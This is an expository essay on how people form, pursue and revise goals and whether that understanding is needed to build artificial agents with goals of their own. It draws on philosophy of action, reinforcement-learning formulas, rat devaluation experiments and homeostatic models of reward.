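# What it would take to understand human decision-making well enough to build agents with their own goals

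## Having goals, and the claim that we do not understand it well enough to build it

A goal, on a common working definition, is a represented future outcome that an agent is disposed to bring about and that guides its behaviour over time. People form goals, choose among them, hold on to them for minutes or decades, and revise or drop them. Philosophers of action, psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists each study part of this, but they share no account of the whole. Machines mostly pursue goals that people give them. Some writers suggest that engineers have not built a robot with general goals of its own because nobody understands well enough what having goals involves.

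### One goal, several timescales

Human goals range from moving a finger to creating a new scientific theory, and each goal generates subgoals that generate more of their own, according to *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System* (2017). Suppose a student wants to become a doctor, which will take her about ten years. Tonight she is studying for an anatomy exam, and right now she is reaching for the textbook. Passing the exam and getting the book are both subgoals, which she adopts because they help her become a doctor. Becoming a doctor might be a final goal, one she pursues for its own sake, but it need not be. Molinaro and Collins (2023) use the same example in *A goal-centric outlook on learning* and point out that such a person might expect a good salary, follow a parent, enjoy how fast she is learning about the human body, or take up the idea "just because".

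She would also like to see a film tonight, and she can have this desire alongside her desire to study without making a mistake. Her intention to study is a settled commitment. Once she has it, she stops comparing the evening's options and starts arranging dinner around the work. Donald Davidson, whose papers of the 1960s set the terms of the modern debate, originally held that an intention is just a suitable desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Philosophers of action now widely reject that reduction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry reports, and give intentions their own role in practical reasoning and long-term planning. The main reference is Michael Bratman's work of 1987. At seven o'clock the student has a desire to see the film and a correct belief about which bus to take, yet she does not intend to go. A defender of the older view can answer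 that her desire to study is stronger, but that does not explain why she leaves the question closed if the film looks better at eight.

Roboticists have to draw some of these boundaries more tightly, because a robot needs a way to detect that it has finished. *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) defines a goal as a set of world states that an agent, in a certain situation, desires to achieve through its own action. It is a set because most details do not matter, so the student becomes a doctor whatever the weather on graduation day. The definition excludes wishes for things she cannot bring about, such as sunshine. It also excludes improvement with no end point, such as learning more anatomy, as opposed to passing Thursday's exam.

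Reward functions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions pay off. The reward function is the rule that gives a number to each outcome, and the programmer normally writes it. A program can learn from such numbers without representing any future outcome at all. Rolf and Asada nevertheless found an exact bridge between rewards and goals. They write the reward for taking action $a$ in context $c$ as

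$$r(c,a) = -\lVert h(c) - f(a)\rVert^2 + e_c(c) + e_a(a)$$

Here $h(c)$ is the goal that the context evokes, $f(a)$ is the effect of the action as the agent detects it, and the last two terms cover penalties or bonuses that depend on the context alone or on the action alone. The closer the effect is to the goal, the higher the reward. They show that any reward function fits this form, which runs against the usual view of reinforcement learning. With finitely many contexts and actions, this can be checked by hand. If the last two terms equal $\lVert h(c)\rVert^2$ and $\lVert f(a)\rVert^2$, expanding the square leaves only $2\,h(c)\cdot f(a)$, and any finite table of rewards can be factored into products of this kind.

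This is useful to an engineer who wants a compact summary of a learner's goals. But if every reward function has goals hidden in it, finding them does not show that the program has goals in the way that the student does.

### What a goal changes

Reinforcement-learning models use states (the features of the situation that the learner takes into account), the actions open to the learner, and rewards. The modeller usually fixes these before learning starts. Molinaro and Collins argue that in people the current goal shapes all three, illustrating this with two skiers who face much the same view. One, trying to find friends, needs to pick out people, considers the shortest way down to them, and is satisfied on arrival. The other, trying to win a slalom race, needs to pick out gates, considers only routes that pass them on the correct side, and is satisfied by a fast time.

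They support this with experiments from many laboratories. Monkeys learned to judge either the colour or the dominant motion of the same moving dots, and activity in their prefrontal cortex depended on which judgement the task required. When people in a brain scanner imagined using various objects to anchor a boat or start a fire, the responses in several cortical areas depended more on how useful an object was for that purpose than on what the object was. Goals also alter what counts as an action. People learn differently when the response is "press the left-most key" than when it is "press the key with the blue label", wherever that key is. As for reward, when all the items in a set are valuable, people decide faster if they have to choose the best one and more slowly if they have to choose the worst. This is easier to explain if value attaches to progress on the task than if it attaches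 to the items themselves.

In most of these studies the experimenter supplied the goal, so they are good evidence about what a goal does once a person has one, but they provide little evidence about how people come to have goals. Molinaro and Collins criticize their own field for this, noting that participants follow the experimenter's objective and researchers tend to ignore the goals participants bring with them. They also concede that their own proposal is circular, because it treats selecting a goal as a choice based on value while holding that goals determine what is rewarding. They think this circularity may be real and might help explain habits and addiction.

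### The barrier argument

The student's ten years involve at least six operations. She has to form the goal of becoming a doctor and choose it over becoming a lawyer. She has to stay with it through a bad second year, and link it to what she does tonight, since having the goal does not by itself make her pick up a book. She must be able to revise it if she faints at the sight of blood or finds that she prefers research. If the goal began as her mother's, she also has to make it her own at some point.

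With these in hand, the claim that ignorance blocks the building of such agents becomes an argument:

1. General goal-directed behaviour requires forming goals, choosing among them, staying with them, linking them to present action, revising them and making them one's own.
2. Engineers cannot supply an operation that nobody can specify.
3. Nobody can yet specify these operations.

Therefore nobody can yet build an agent with general goal-directed behaviour.

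The word "general" matters because engineers routinely specify narrow goals. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates a system's mission from the goals that serve it. Some goals are invariant, meaning the system must satisfy them continuously, and others are transient and drive its daily activity. A driverless car, for example, has a transient goal of reaching an address and an invariant goal of avoiding collisions, and its designers can add or change goals without changing the mission. The argument concerns an agent that could set its own goals instead of relying on designers and passengers to set them, as the car does.

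The argument must also use "specify" in the same sense throughout. The word could mean describing how people perform an operation, or writing down any mechanism that performs it, human or not. Ignorance about people establishes only that nobody can give the description. The argument depends on whether engineers need even a written mechanism, given that they now train systems to do things that no one has spelled out.

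### Who claims what

Hardly anyone in the literature makes the whole argument that we must understand goals better before we can build agents that have their own. Molinaro and Collins say that computational theories of learning and decision-making often take goals as given, and that we lack comprehensive models of how goals are created, set and pursued. They expect better theories to help with artificial agents too, but they do not say that such agents must wait for them. In *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* (2020), O'Reilly called it a central challenge to define with computational precision what a goal is and how it functions in the brain. He added that reinforcement-learning models typically have a single overriding goal of collecting as much reward as possible. He hoped that an artificial system with human-like motivation would help people understand their own motivation, which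 reverses the order that the argument assumes.

The most explicit statement about robots dates from 2014, when Rolf and Asada wrote that neither robotics and machine learning, nor neuroscience, nor psychology offered even general hints about how an agent that starts with no goals could acquire them. They then proposed a mechanism themselves, so they did not see the gap as a reason to stop building. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) lists creating new goals among the human abilities that computers have yet to match, and calls goal creation and handling "a grand challenge of autonomy". Hobbs and Gordon (2010), in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, complained more mildly that robots could do remarkable things physically but were much weaker at simulating or interpreting human thinking. They responded by attempting a specification, with logical axioms for trying, success, failure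 and importance.

Other authors describe what current AI systems lack. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) states most bluntly that these systems cannot generate, adjust or abandon goals based on internal evaluation or changing conditions, and that their goals exist only as prompts, reward functions or task specifications. In a survey, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) find that systems that plan and use tools still depend on outside instructions and cannot maintain goals on their own over extended interactions. Chai and Railton (2026), who break agency down into seven capacities in *Agency in Humans and AI*, write more carefully that people "mostly" set the goals of today's AI agents, while the agents form subgoals and plans; animals and people also revise their end goals. Their wording is more accurate, because a program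 that splits a coding task into steps and gives up on a step that fails has abandoned a subgoal. The claim in *Bridging the Gap* can therefore be true only of final goals.

None of this amounts to the claim that we lack such machines because we lack understanding. The closest is The Transmitter's essay *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, which states that "we still do not know how to build" an autonomous AI system that can clean a house or run a lab, and that doing so will likely require insights from animals. The first point agrees with Scientific American's description of commercial robotics. Engineers design many current robots to do one job in a well-defined space, and these remain far from a general household helper, though roboticists disagree broadly about how fast that will change. For the second point, the essay relies on the history of machine vision, where researchers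 spent decades assembling separate tricks such as edge detectors and got brittle systems. This precedent is an odd choice, because engineers did eventually build machine vision that works, and the essay concedes that people still debate how much understanding came with it.

*Machine wanting* (2013) goes further and holds that anyone who wants to simulate human-style interaction must first understand the physical structure of goal-directed systems. In a call for research proposals, the Templeton Foundation asserts that very little is known about what wants are, but it only asks what the technical barriers are to machines that are goal-directed in something like the biological sense.

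*We are confused about agency* takes its title from a common refrain among AI-safety researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They usually take the same ignorance as a reason to delay AI instead, until certain mathematical work is done. Their worry makes sense only if developers could build powerful systems while still confused.

### Five answers to "what is a goal?"

Whether or not the argument is right, there is a real gap in understanding, starting with what the word "goal" means. *What's the Goal?* (Migó and Treadway, 2026), a paper on depression and anxiety, reports that researchers have no consensus on how to define a goal in a form they can measure or model. It lists five definitions in use, two of which rely on a policy, a rule for which action to take in each situation. The examples below apply the definitions to the student and to machines.

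| A goal is ... | The student's goal would be ... | A machine that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| a desired state | being a doctor | a navigation system with a stored destination |
| a temporally extended sub-policy, a routine that runs until some stopping point | her routine of revising until the exam | a vacuum cleaner with a routine for returning to its charger |
| something like a habit, a stable pattern to which behaviour returns | the studying to which her evenings keep returning | a walking robot that recovers its gait after a push |
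| a reward function | whatever scores events as good or bad for her career | any reinforcement learner |
| a task set, the rules of attention and response for a task | reading for facts that an examiner might ask about | a network that sorts the same pictures by colour or by shape on cue |

In ordinary cases, a person can have a goal under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose the student has stopped wanting to be a doctor but still sits down with her books every evening. She has lost her goal if a goal is a desired state, but she still has it if a goal is a stable pattern of behaviour. Migó and Treadway add their own definition, in which a goal is a hidden higher-order construct that determines which lower-level learning and decision processes a person applies.

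Engineering need not wait for agreement on what a word means. Plant breeders, for example, do their work even though biologists have never settled what a species is. Migó and Treadway also note broad agreement that goals limit which outcomes a person values, which states and actions are relevant, and how far ahead the person looks. But in their own field, the problem goes beyond definitions. A volunteer in a laboratory task who is trying to avoid embarrassment may make the same choices as one who learns poorly from reward. A researcher who assumes that everyone is trying to win points will then diagnose a learning deficit that the volunteer doesn't have.

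*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the more radical claim that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Part of the argument concerns how precisely a goal can be specified. The student's evening of studying anatomy fits the goal of becoming a doctor, but it fits the goal of becoming a surgeon, or a surgeon in her home town, equally well. If nothing in her behaviour or her brain distinguishes between these goals, an exact specification of her goal may not exist.

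Roboticists on the GOAL-Robots project use a stricter definition. Robohub's *Future robots will learn through curiosity and self-generated goals* reports that they define a goal as an internal representation that an agent can activate when the thing represented is out of view, and that then steers the agent's attention, action and learning. Engineers have been building machines with goals for decades if a goal is a reward function, but far fewer machines meet the GOAL-Robots definition. To tell which ones do, an observer needs a way to find out whether a represented outcome is driving the behaviour or a cue is merely triggering it.

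## What makes behaviour goal-directed

### Feedback control

A thermostat is a very simple device that appears to pursue a goal. Someone turns the dial to 20 degrees, the set point. A sensor measures the room at 18. The device subtracts the measurement from the set point to get the error, here 2 degrees, and keeps the heater on as long as the error is positive. This correction warms the air, which changes the next measurement, and the loop runs again. Engineers call this feedback control. It brings the room to 20 degrees on a mild day, on a cold day and with a window open, without anyone having to list those situations in advance.

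Interfering with the thermostat makes it easier to judge whether it is pursuing a warm room or merely reacting to a cold sensor. If someone turns the dial down to 15, the heater stops, so the device responds when the target changes. But if an electrician mistakenly wires the switch to an air conditioner, the room cools, the gap between its temperature and the target grows, and the thermostat leaves the switch on. Nothing in the thermostat represents the fact that closing the switch warms the room. Its designer knew that fact and built a device that works only while it holds.

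Tomasello (2025), in *Agency and Intentionality*, builds on the same loop. He argues that no organism can inherit a ready response to every situation it might meet, so some have evolved as feedback control systems that pursue goals. These organisms also make informed decisions about how best to pursue a goal in the present situation, and they monitor whether their actions work. He calls them psychological agents and sorts them into types by how they regulate themselves. Humans also form joint and collective agents with one another.

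The thermostat falls well short of this standard. It can only switch one heater on or off, so it has no choice of means. It measures the room's temperature but not whether its action is helping, which is why the miswired one runs all night. A cat stalking a bird can creep forward or wait, and can abandon its approach if the bird notices. But deciding and monitoring happen inside the cat, so an observer who sees only the pounce needs another way to tell what it was for.

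### Taking the value out of the outcome

A rat that presses a lever for food pellets might press because it wants pellets and pressing brings them. Or earlier pellets might have strengthened a tendency to press whenever the lever is there. The psychologist Edward Thorndike called the principle that actions become more likely after leading to reward the law of effect. Both explanations predict the same pressing as long as the pellets are good, but they predict different behaviour if the pellets lose their value while the rat is away from the lever.

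Adams and Dickinson (1981) arranged this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one type of food and received another type regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food they had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) explains that they did this by pairing the food several times with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes illness. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it now produced nothing. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls.

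The controls had also acquired an aversion, and a later test confirmed that it was about as strong, so general sickness cannot explain the difference. Pressing produced no food in the decisive test, because a rat that pressed and tasted the nasty pellet could have learned afresh to stop. No rat had therefore ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked. The rats had learned separately that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad, and their behaviour combined the two. A bare tendency to press, with no information about which food follows, would have left both groups pressing equally.

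The same test would work on the student. If she still revises tonight after learning that no medical school will ever admit her, becoming a doctor was probably not her reason for revising.

Later experiments showed that pairing a food with illness does not always make rats work less for it. In the early 1990s, Balleine and Dickinson found that after a single pairing of sugar solution with illness, rats pressed a lever less only if they had since tasted the sugar again. Robert Rescorla, using a different apparatus, found that rats responded less even without re-tasting. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. They trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and gave them an injection that caused illness either immediately after they had earned sugar or six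 hours later, too late to devalue it. The next day, with no sugar on offer, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and those given a chance to taste the sugar again performed the first action less often as well.

So a rat can still set out towards a food that has lost its value, even though that loss already weakens the last step towards it. Balleine and colleagues attribute the last step to a Pavlovian process, roughly a learned reaction to the approach of food, and the first step to a value that the rat has to learn by experience. If they are right, an animal's knowledge of which outcome an action brings is separate from its knowledge of what that outcome is now worth, and one can be up to date when the other is not.

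Psychologists call an action habitual if it persists after its outcome has been devalued. There is weaker evidence than one might expect for the textbook claim that long practice turns goal-directed actions into habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) notes that numerous studies have produced habits in rats by overtraining, but reports five failures to do the same in people. Even in rats, the effect depends on the set-up. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), rats earned rewards according to how many times they pressed a lever, and their goal-directed control appeared to grow with training.

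The results can also mislead. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the devaluation is too weak, goal-directed actions look like habits. A volunteer who has eaten enough chocolate to like it less, but still likes it, will sensibly keep working for it. The main alternative test reverses the link between action and outcome, so that responding now prevents the reward, as the electrician did with the thermostat. But Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that this test doesn't detect habits in people. A drop in responding is therefore good evidence that a represented outcome was guiding the action, but continued responding is much weaker evidence that none was.

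### Stored values and models

Reinforcement-learning theory offers a mechanism for each kind of behaviour. A model-free learner stores one number for each action, its value so far. After taking action $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it adjusts that number:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward the learner expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the learner corrects in each update. This rule expresses the law of effect mathematically, and the stored number does not record what the reward was or how the action led to it.

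A model-based learner stores facts about the world and works out the value of an action when it needs one. It keeps an estimate $P(s \mid a)$ of how likely action $a$ is to lead to state $s$, and an estimate $V(s)$ of what that state is worth. Experience corrects both estimates. For the worth of the state just visited, the correction has the familiar form, and the learner then recomputes the value of every action:

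$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r - V(s)\,], \qquad Q(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,V(s)$$

Suppose button A opens a pink room 70 per cent of the time and a blue room 30 per cent of the time, and button B does the reverse. Every value starts at 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The learner presses A, lands in the less likely blue room, and finds a coin worth 1.

The model-free learner raises A to $0.5 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.75$ and leaves B at 0.5, so it presses A again. The model-based learner raises the blue room to 0.75 and leaves the pink room at 0.5. It then values A at $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$ and B at $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$. It presses B, which it has never tried, because B is more likely to lead to the blue room.

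Devaluation is easy to add to this example. If the learner finds out that coins from the blue room are counterfeit, the model-based version sets that room's value to 0, which lowers B to 0.15, and it switches to A, at 0.35, before pressing anything. The model-free version still values A at 0.75 because of a coin that is now worthless, and it would have to receive some counterfeit coins before that value fell. Kool, Cushman and Gershman describe the trade-off in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*: stored values are quick to look up but inflexible, while planning adapts to a local change but takes more time and computation.

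With two buttons and two rooms, two lines of arithmetic specify how a goal guides present action, and a program that follows them passes the devaluation test. This contradicts the barrier argument's assumption that nobody can specify it. So the barrier isn't the basic idea of acting for the sake of an outcome, though the example doesn't show how to scale the calculation up to a student with ten years of possible evenings ahead of her.

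### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, used much the same set-up to find out which kind of learner people are. Seventeen adults each completed 201 trials in a brain scanner. On every trial they first chose between two Tibetan characters, and the choice led to one of two coloured states with the 70 to 30 odds above. They knew in advance that each character led mainly to one state, but had to learn which. In the state they reached, they chose between two more options, each with its own chance of winning money. Those chances drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so participants had to keep learning which options were best.

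What they did next after each kind of trial should reveal how they were choosing:

| What just happened | A model-free learner tends to | A model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| usual state, money | repeat the opening choice | repeat it |
| unusual state, money | repeat it | switch |
| usual state, no money | switch | switch |
| unusual state, no money | switch | repeat it |

People did some of both. Winning made them more likely to repeat the opening choice, as the model-free rule predicts, but this effect also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual state, as planning predicts. Across the group, both effects were far beyond chance. Of the 17 participants, 14 clearly showed the effect of reward, 10 showed the effect of planning, and 7 showed both. Daw and colleagues then fitted a learner that takes a weighted average of the two rules' values. The median weight was 61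 per cent on the model-free values and 39 on the model-based ones.

The scans complicated the idea of two separate systems. Activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, tracks reward prediction errors, and researchers had attributed it to model-free learning. But it reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, and the model-based part was larger in people who planned more. The paper raises the possibility that planning trains the stored values, so that a person can later act on an old plan without working it out again. A stored value might then be a product of earlier reasoning, which would make the line between acting for a goal and acting from habit less clear than the definitions suggest.

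The 39 per cent figure is a poor measure of how goal-directed people are. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) show that planning does not improve performance in this task, so participants who felt it was not worth the effort were right. Planning also needs spare attention. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sometimes had to hold two numbers in mind as they played, and on those trials planning had almost no influence on their choices. They suggest that people plan when the extra reward justifies the mental effort, which is itself a fairly sensible way to pursue a goal.

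The division of choices into model-based and model-free is also open to doubt. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, show by simulation that model-free strategies can look model-based under certain conditions. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* raises the possibility that some apparently model-free choices are instead sequences of actions that a person repeats as a unit. Behaviour in a single task can therefore mislead in either direction. The devaluation experiments are less prone to this problem because the rats had no chance to learn the right answer by trial and error.

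### What has to be inside

Psychologists explain these results by saying that the animal represents an outcome and wants it. Philosophers have argued for sixty years about whether that kind of explanation is causal.

On the standard causal theory, which goes back to Davidson, behaviour is directed at a goal only if the agent's desire for that goal and a belief about how to achieve it cause the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber, wanting a haircut and believing that Gus will give him one. Larry might also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. Davidson argues that only causation can explain the difference, since Larry's desire for a haircut caused him to go and his desire for a soda did not.

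Davidson himself found a problem with the view that an action is intentional when the beliefs and desires that justify it also cause it. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement they would justify, yet he didn't let go intentionally. Several proposed solutions bring back feedback, by which a movement is adjusted as it happens. If the rope had been stickier, a climber who meant to let go would have opened his hands wider, whereas the nervous climber's hands would have slipped in the same way. Harry Frankfurt argued that whether something guides the movement while it happens matters more than what set it off. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, but these proposals add to a theory about beliefs and desires something very like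 the feedback control in a thermostat.

Other philosophers deny that the explanation is causal and hold that it simply cites the purpose. To pick out Larry's real reason, they can appeal to what he would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it tasted bad, but not if it were unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. This is effectively a devaluation test, with the value removed in thought instead of with lithium chloride. Devaluation experiments therefore can't settle the dispute, since both sides expect the behaviour to change when the value does.

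Elizabeth Anscombe instead starts from the agent's own understanding of his action. Suppose a man is moving his arm up and down. If we keep asking him why, he answers that he is working a pump to send poisoned water to a house, because he wants to kill the people inside and so bring about world peace. His answers give the order of means and ends, and each describes something he is doing intentionally only because he understands it under that description. He knows what he is doing without watching his arm. His knowledge also sets the standard for the action, so if he does something else by accident, "the mistake is in the performance".

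One argument for this view is that a man who says he did not realize he was pumping water was not doing it intentionally. Critics answer that people say this when they had no idea at all, so the argument shows at most that an intentional action cannot be one the agent is completely unaware of. Anscombe's account captures the student's ability to say what tonight's reading is for, which a count of lever presses misses. The account is hard to apply to a rat, because nobody can ask a rat why it is pressing the lever.

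Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an observer may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour, whatever its inner states. Even a thermostat may qualify in a small way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency explains that most defenders of the causal theory are instead realists, who require internal states with the right content. Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argues for realism from error. Suppose a student boards the wrong bus because she has the route wrong. He thinks that explaining both her mistake and her ability to learn from it requires a representation that really exists in her and affects what she does.

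Realists still have to explain which states count as representing goals. The thermostat's dial affects what the heater does, but it is unclear whether the dial represents a warm room. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, addresses this problem for motor commands, error signals and other states that direct behaviour. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires an agent to be able to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The model-based learner with its two buttons meets this demanding condition in a simple form, but the thermostat does not.

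The rat results give realists some support. An observer who assumed that the rats wanted sugar before the illness but not after it would expect both actions in the sequence to decline together. They didn't, and the explanation depends on how rats learn and store the value of sugar. A follower of Dennett can fairly reply that the intentional stance was only ever an approximation, useful until it fails. But anyone building an agent needs to know what to do after it fails.

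### Several goals at once

In each of these experiments the subject has one main goal. An agent with several goals can be good at working out how to reach each one and still make no progress. For example, a robot might clean whenever its battery is above 20 per cent and head for the charger whenever it is below. It leaves the charger at 21 per cent, drops to 19 in the doorway and turns back, so it never reaches the kitchen, even though each move is correct by its priorities at that moment.

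Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that accounts of agency should include whatever prevents an agent's goals from defeating one another. His example is a buffet where he wants the food but also wants his friends to think well of him. Unless he weighs these goals against each other in a fairly stable way, he will undo at one moment what he did for the other goal a moment before. Accounts that ascribe goals purely from behaviour, such as Dennett's, already require some coherence, because behaviour that kept undoing itself would show no pattern from which to infer goals. Realists have to add coherence as a separate requirement, because if each inner state has its content individually, a system could contain any number of well-formed goals that defeat one another.

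Shea treats the sophistication of a system's coherence mechanisms as one dimension of how much of an agent it is. He does not require perfect consistency, which would disqualify people. He adds that more complex planning increases the need for coherence mechanisms, because projects can interfere with each other in more ways. Designers would have to build these mechanisms into the architecture or produce them through training. An unsigned comment beneath his 2026 summary of the paper accepts the distinction but argues that a realist who holds that representations have their content individually must still explain how a system of them becomes coherent.

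A crude mechanism is enough for the robot. Its designer can make it charge to 80 per cent before leaving, which works because the robot stops comparing the two goals for a while. It is much harder to say what plays this role in a person with a job, a family and an anatomy exam, and an experiment with one lever or one kind of payment is unlikely to reveal it.

These experiments also could not reveal where a goal comes from, because the experimenter again supplied it. Devaluation can show an animal giving up on an outcome that has lost its value, but not an animal taking up a goal that nobody arranged for it. Both learning rules have the same gap because they take $r$ as an external input. A planner with a perfect model of the two rooms would have no reason to prefer either room if the experimenter had never put a coin in one of them.

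## Where people's goals come from

### Bodily needs

When an animal runs low on energy, it finds food attractive without deciding to, and goes looking for some. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a formula for the reward $r$, which both learning rules in the previous section took as an external input.

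They treat the body as a list of quantities, such as glucose, water and temperature, each with a set point. The drive $D$ measures how far the body is from all its set points together. The reward for an outcome is the drop in drive that it brings:

$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i \lvert h_i^* - h_i \rvert^{\,n}}, \qquad r(H,K) = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

Here $H$ is the list of present levels $h_i$, each with its set point $h_i^*$, and $K$ is the list of changes the outcome makes to those levels. The constants $n$ and $m$ control how steeply the drive rises as a need grows. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive of an animal with only one need is the squared distance between the present level and its set point.

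Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and a meal adds 20 units. An animal at 60 starts with a drive of $40^2 = 1{,}600$ and ends at 80 with a drive of $20^2 = 400$, so the meal brings a reward of 1,200. An animal at 90 starts with a drive of 100, overshoots to 110 and ends with a drive of 100, so the same meal brings a reward of 0. For an animal at 95, the reward would be −200, which is a punishment. Needs also interfere with one another. If the animal at 60 is also 60 units short of water, the meal's reward falls to about 317. This fits the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

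Keramati and Gutkin prove that if an animal gives less weight to later rewards, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps its body closest to the set points over time. The condition is needed because falling from 100 to 60 gives a reward of −1,600 and climbing back gives +1,600. An animal that weighted all times equally would therefore have no reason to avoid nearly starving, as long as it recovered later.

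The formula also removes an old circularity. Psychologists explained behaviour by saying that animals seek reward, then often defined reward as whatever animals seek. A physiologist can measure an animal's distance from a set point without watching what it chooses.

Theories of this kind have trouble explaining one experiment. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount through a tube into the stomach, although both relieve thirst. Animals also like saccharin, which has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal estimates from taste how much good a food or drink will do, and that this estimate produces the reward before digestion has any effect. This would explain why saccharin is rewarding and water delivered straight to the stomach is not. It also fits the finding that animals stopped working for water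 once they had received a certain total, whether by mouth or by tube. But it makes the theory harder to refute, because a taste for almost anything useless could be explained as an overestimate.

In this theory, an animal acquires new goals by learning what restores its balance, and it can act before that balance is disturbed. When a cue regularly preceded injections of alcohol, which lower body temperature, animals learned to counteract the cooling, and by the eighth day their temperature barely fell. On the ninth day they got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The set points themselves do not change. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution fixes them, so the theory explains how an animal finds new ways to get what it already needs.

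### Set points for careers

Nobody inherits a set point for being a doctor, but Juechems and Summerfield propose in *Where does value come from?* that people form new set points as they learn, for such things as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. Much the same formula then applies to these as to inherited ones. They start from what they call the reward paradox, which is that a natural environment, unlike a video game, doesn't award points. The taste of an apple is only a sensation, and the animal has to work out what it is worth. A hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous before an exam, and less again to a committed vegetarian, whose moral attitude is hard to treat as part of the external environment.

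Their main example is a school student choosing a career. To compare careers by their total future reward, she would have to search through more possible lives than she could ever consider. They suggest that she instead adopts a goal, such as becoming a lawyer, and then favours whatever brings her closer to it, which means getting into law school, studying for her exams and seeing less of her friends. Most of her later decisions then take little computation, but only because she has already made the demanding one, which was adopting the goal.

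There is reasonable evidence that people track such distances. In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. Their choices depended on how many animals were on offer and how unbalanced the zoo already was. Activity in one part of the medial prefrontal cortex reflected the imbalance, and activity in another reflected how much a choice corrected it. But the payment rule made a balanced zoo the profitable one, so the experimenters had effectively chosen the set point. A study of New York taxi drivers is stronger evidence because the drivers chose their own targets. They tended to stop work after earning a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would have paid unusually well.

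The analogy with hunger is also weakest for money. The drive formula is symmetrical around the set point, so income above it should be as unwelcome as food after a full meal, but for many rich people it plainly isn't. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that a set point for wealth seems incongruous. They also accept that some behaviour comes from liking alone, such as taking another bite of dessert on a full stomach.

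They explain value by distance from a goal, but acknowledge a larger gap in explaining how the set points are determined: "we do not know how goals are computed". They suggest that people may reason from simple needs to more complex goals, or pick goals up from friends and advertising, and that the process is probably "at least partly arbitrary".

### Stepping stones to reward

A goal can begin as a means to something else. Molinaro and Collins describe two ways this happens. In model-free learning, a learner that repeatedly satisfies its needs by passing through some state can store a value for that state, and then start to aim for it. In model-based learning, the learner can plan, as when a student who has never held a medical degree infers that one leads to a salary and that a salary leads to a comfortable home.

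So far these are only subgoals, and under this learning rule alone, storing their values would not turn them into final goals. A stored value does not record what the state was useful for, so a subgoal can persist for a while after it stops being useful. Someone who saved money for security might go on saving for a while after becoming secure. But the stored value falls with each visit that leads to nothing good. With a learning rate of 0.5, a value of 0.75 falls to 0.375 after one such visit and below 0.1 after three, so the saver's goal should fade.

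The pursuit would last if reaching the goal were itself rewarding, as it is in Juechems and Summerfield's formula. But their formula applies only once a set point exists. The stored value explains why a person might start to pursue something for its own sake, but neither theory describes how a stored value becomes a set point.

### Copying other people

People also adopt goals from each other, which psychologists call goal contagion. They see what someone does, infer the goal behind it, and take up that goal. Copying spares them the work of estimating the goal's value themselves, since other people's pursuit of it suggests that it is desirable, attainable and not too demanding. For example, a student whose aunt is a doctor can see signs of all three in the aunt's career.

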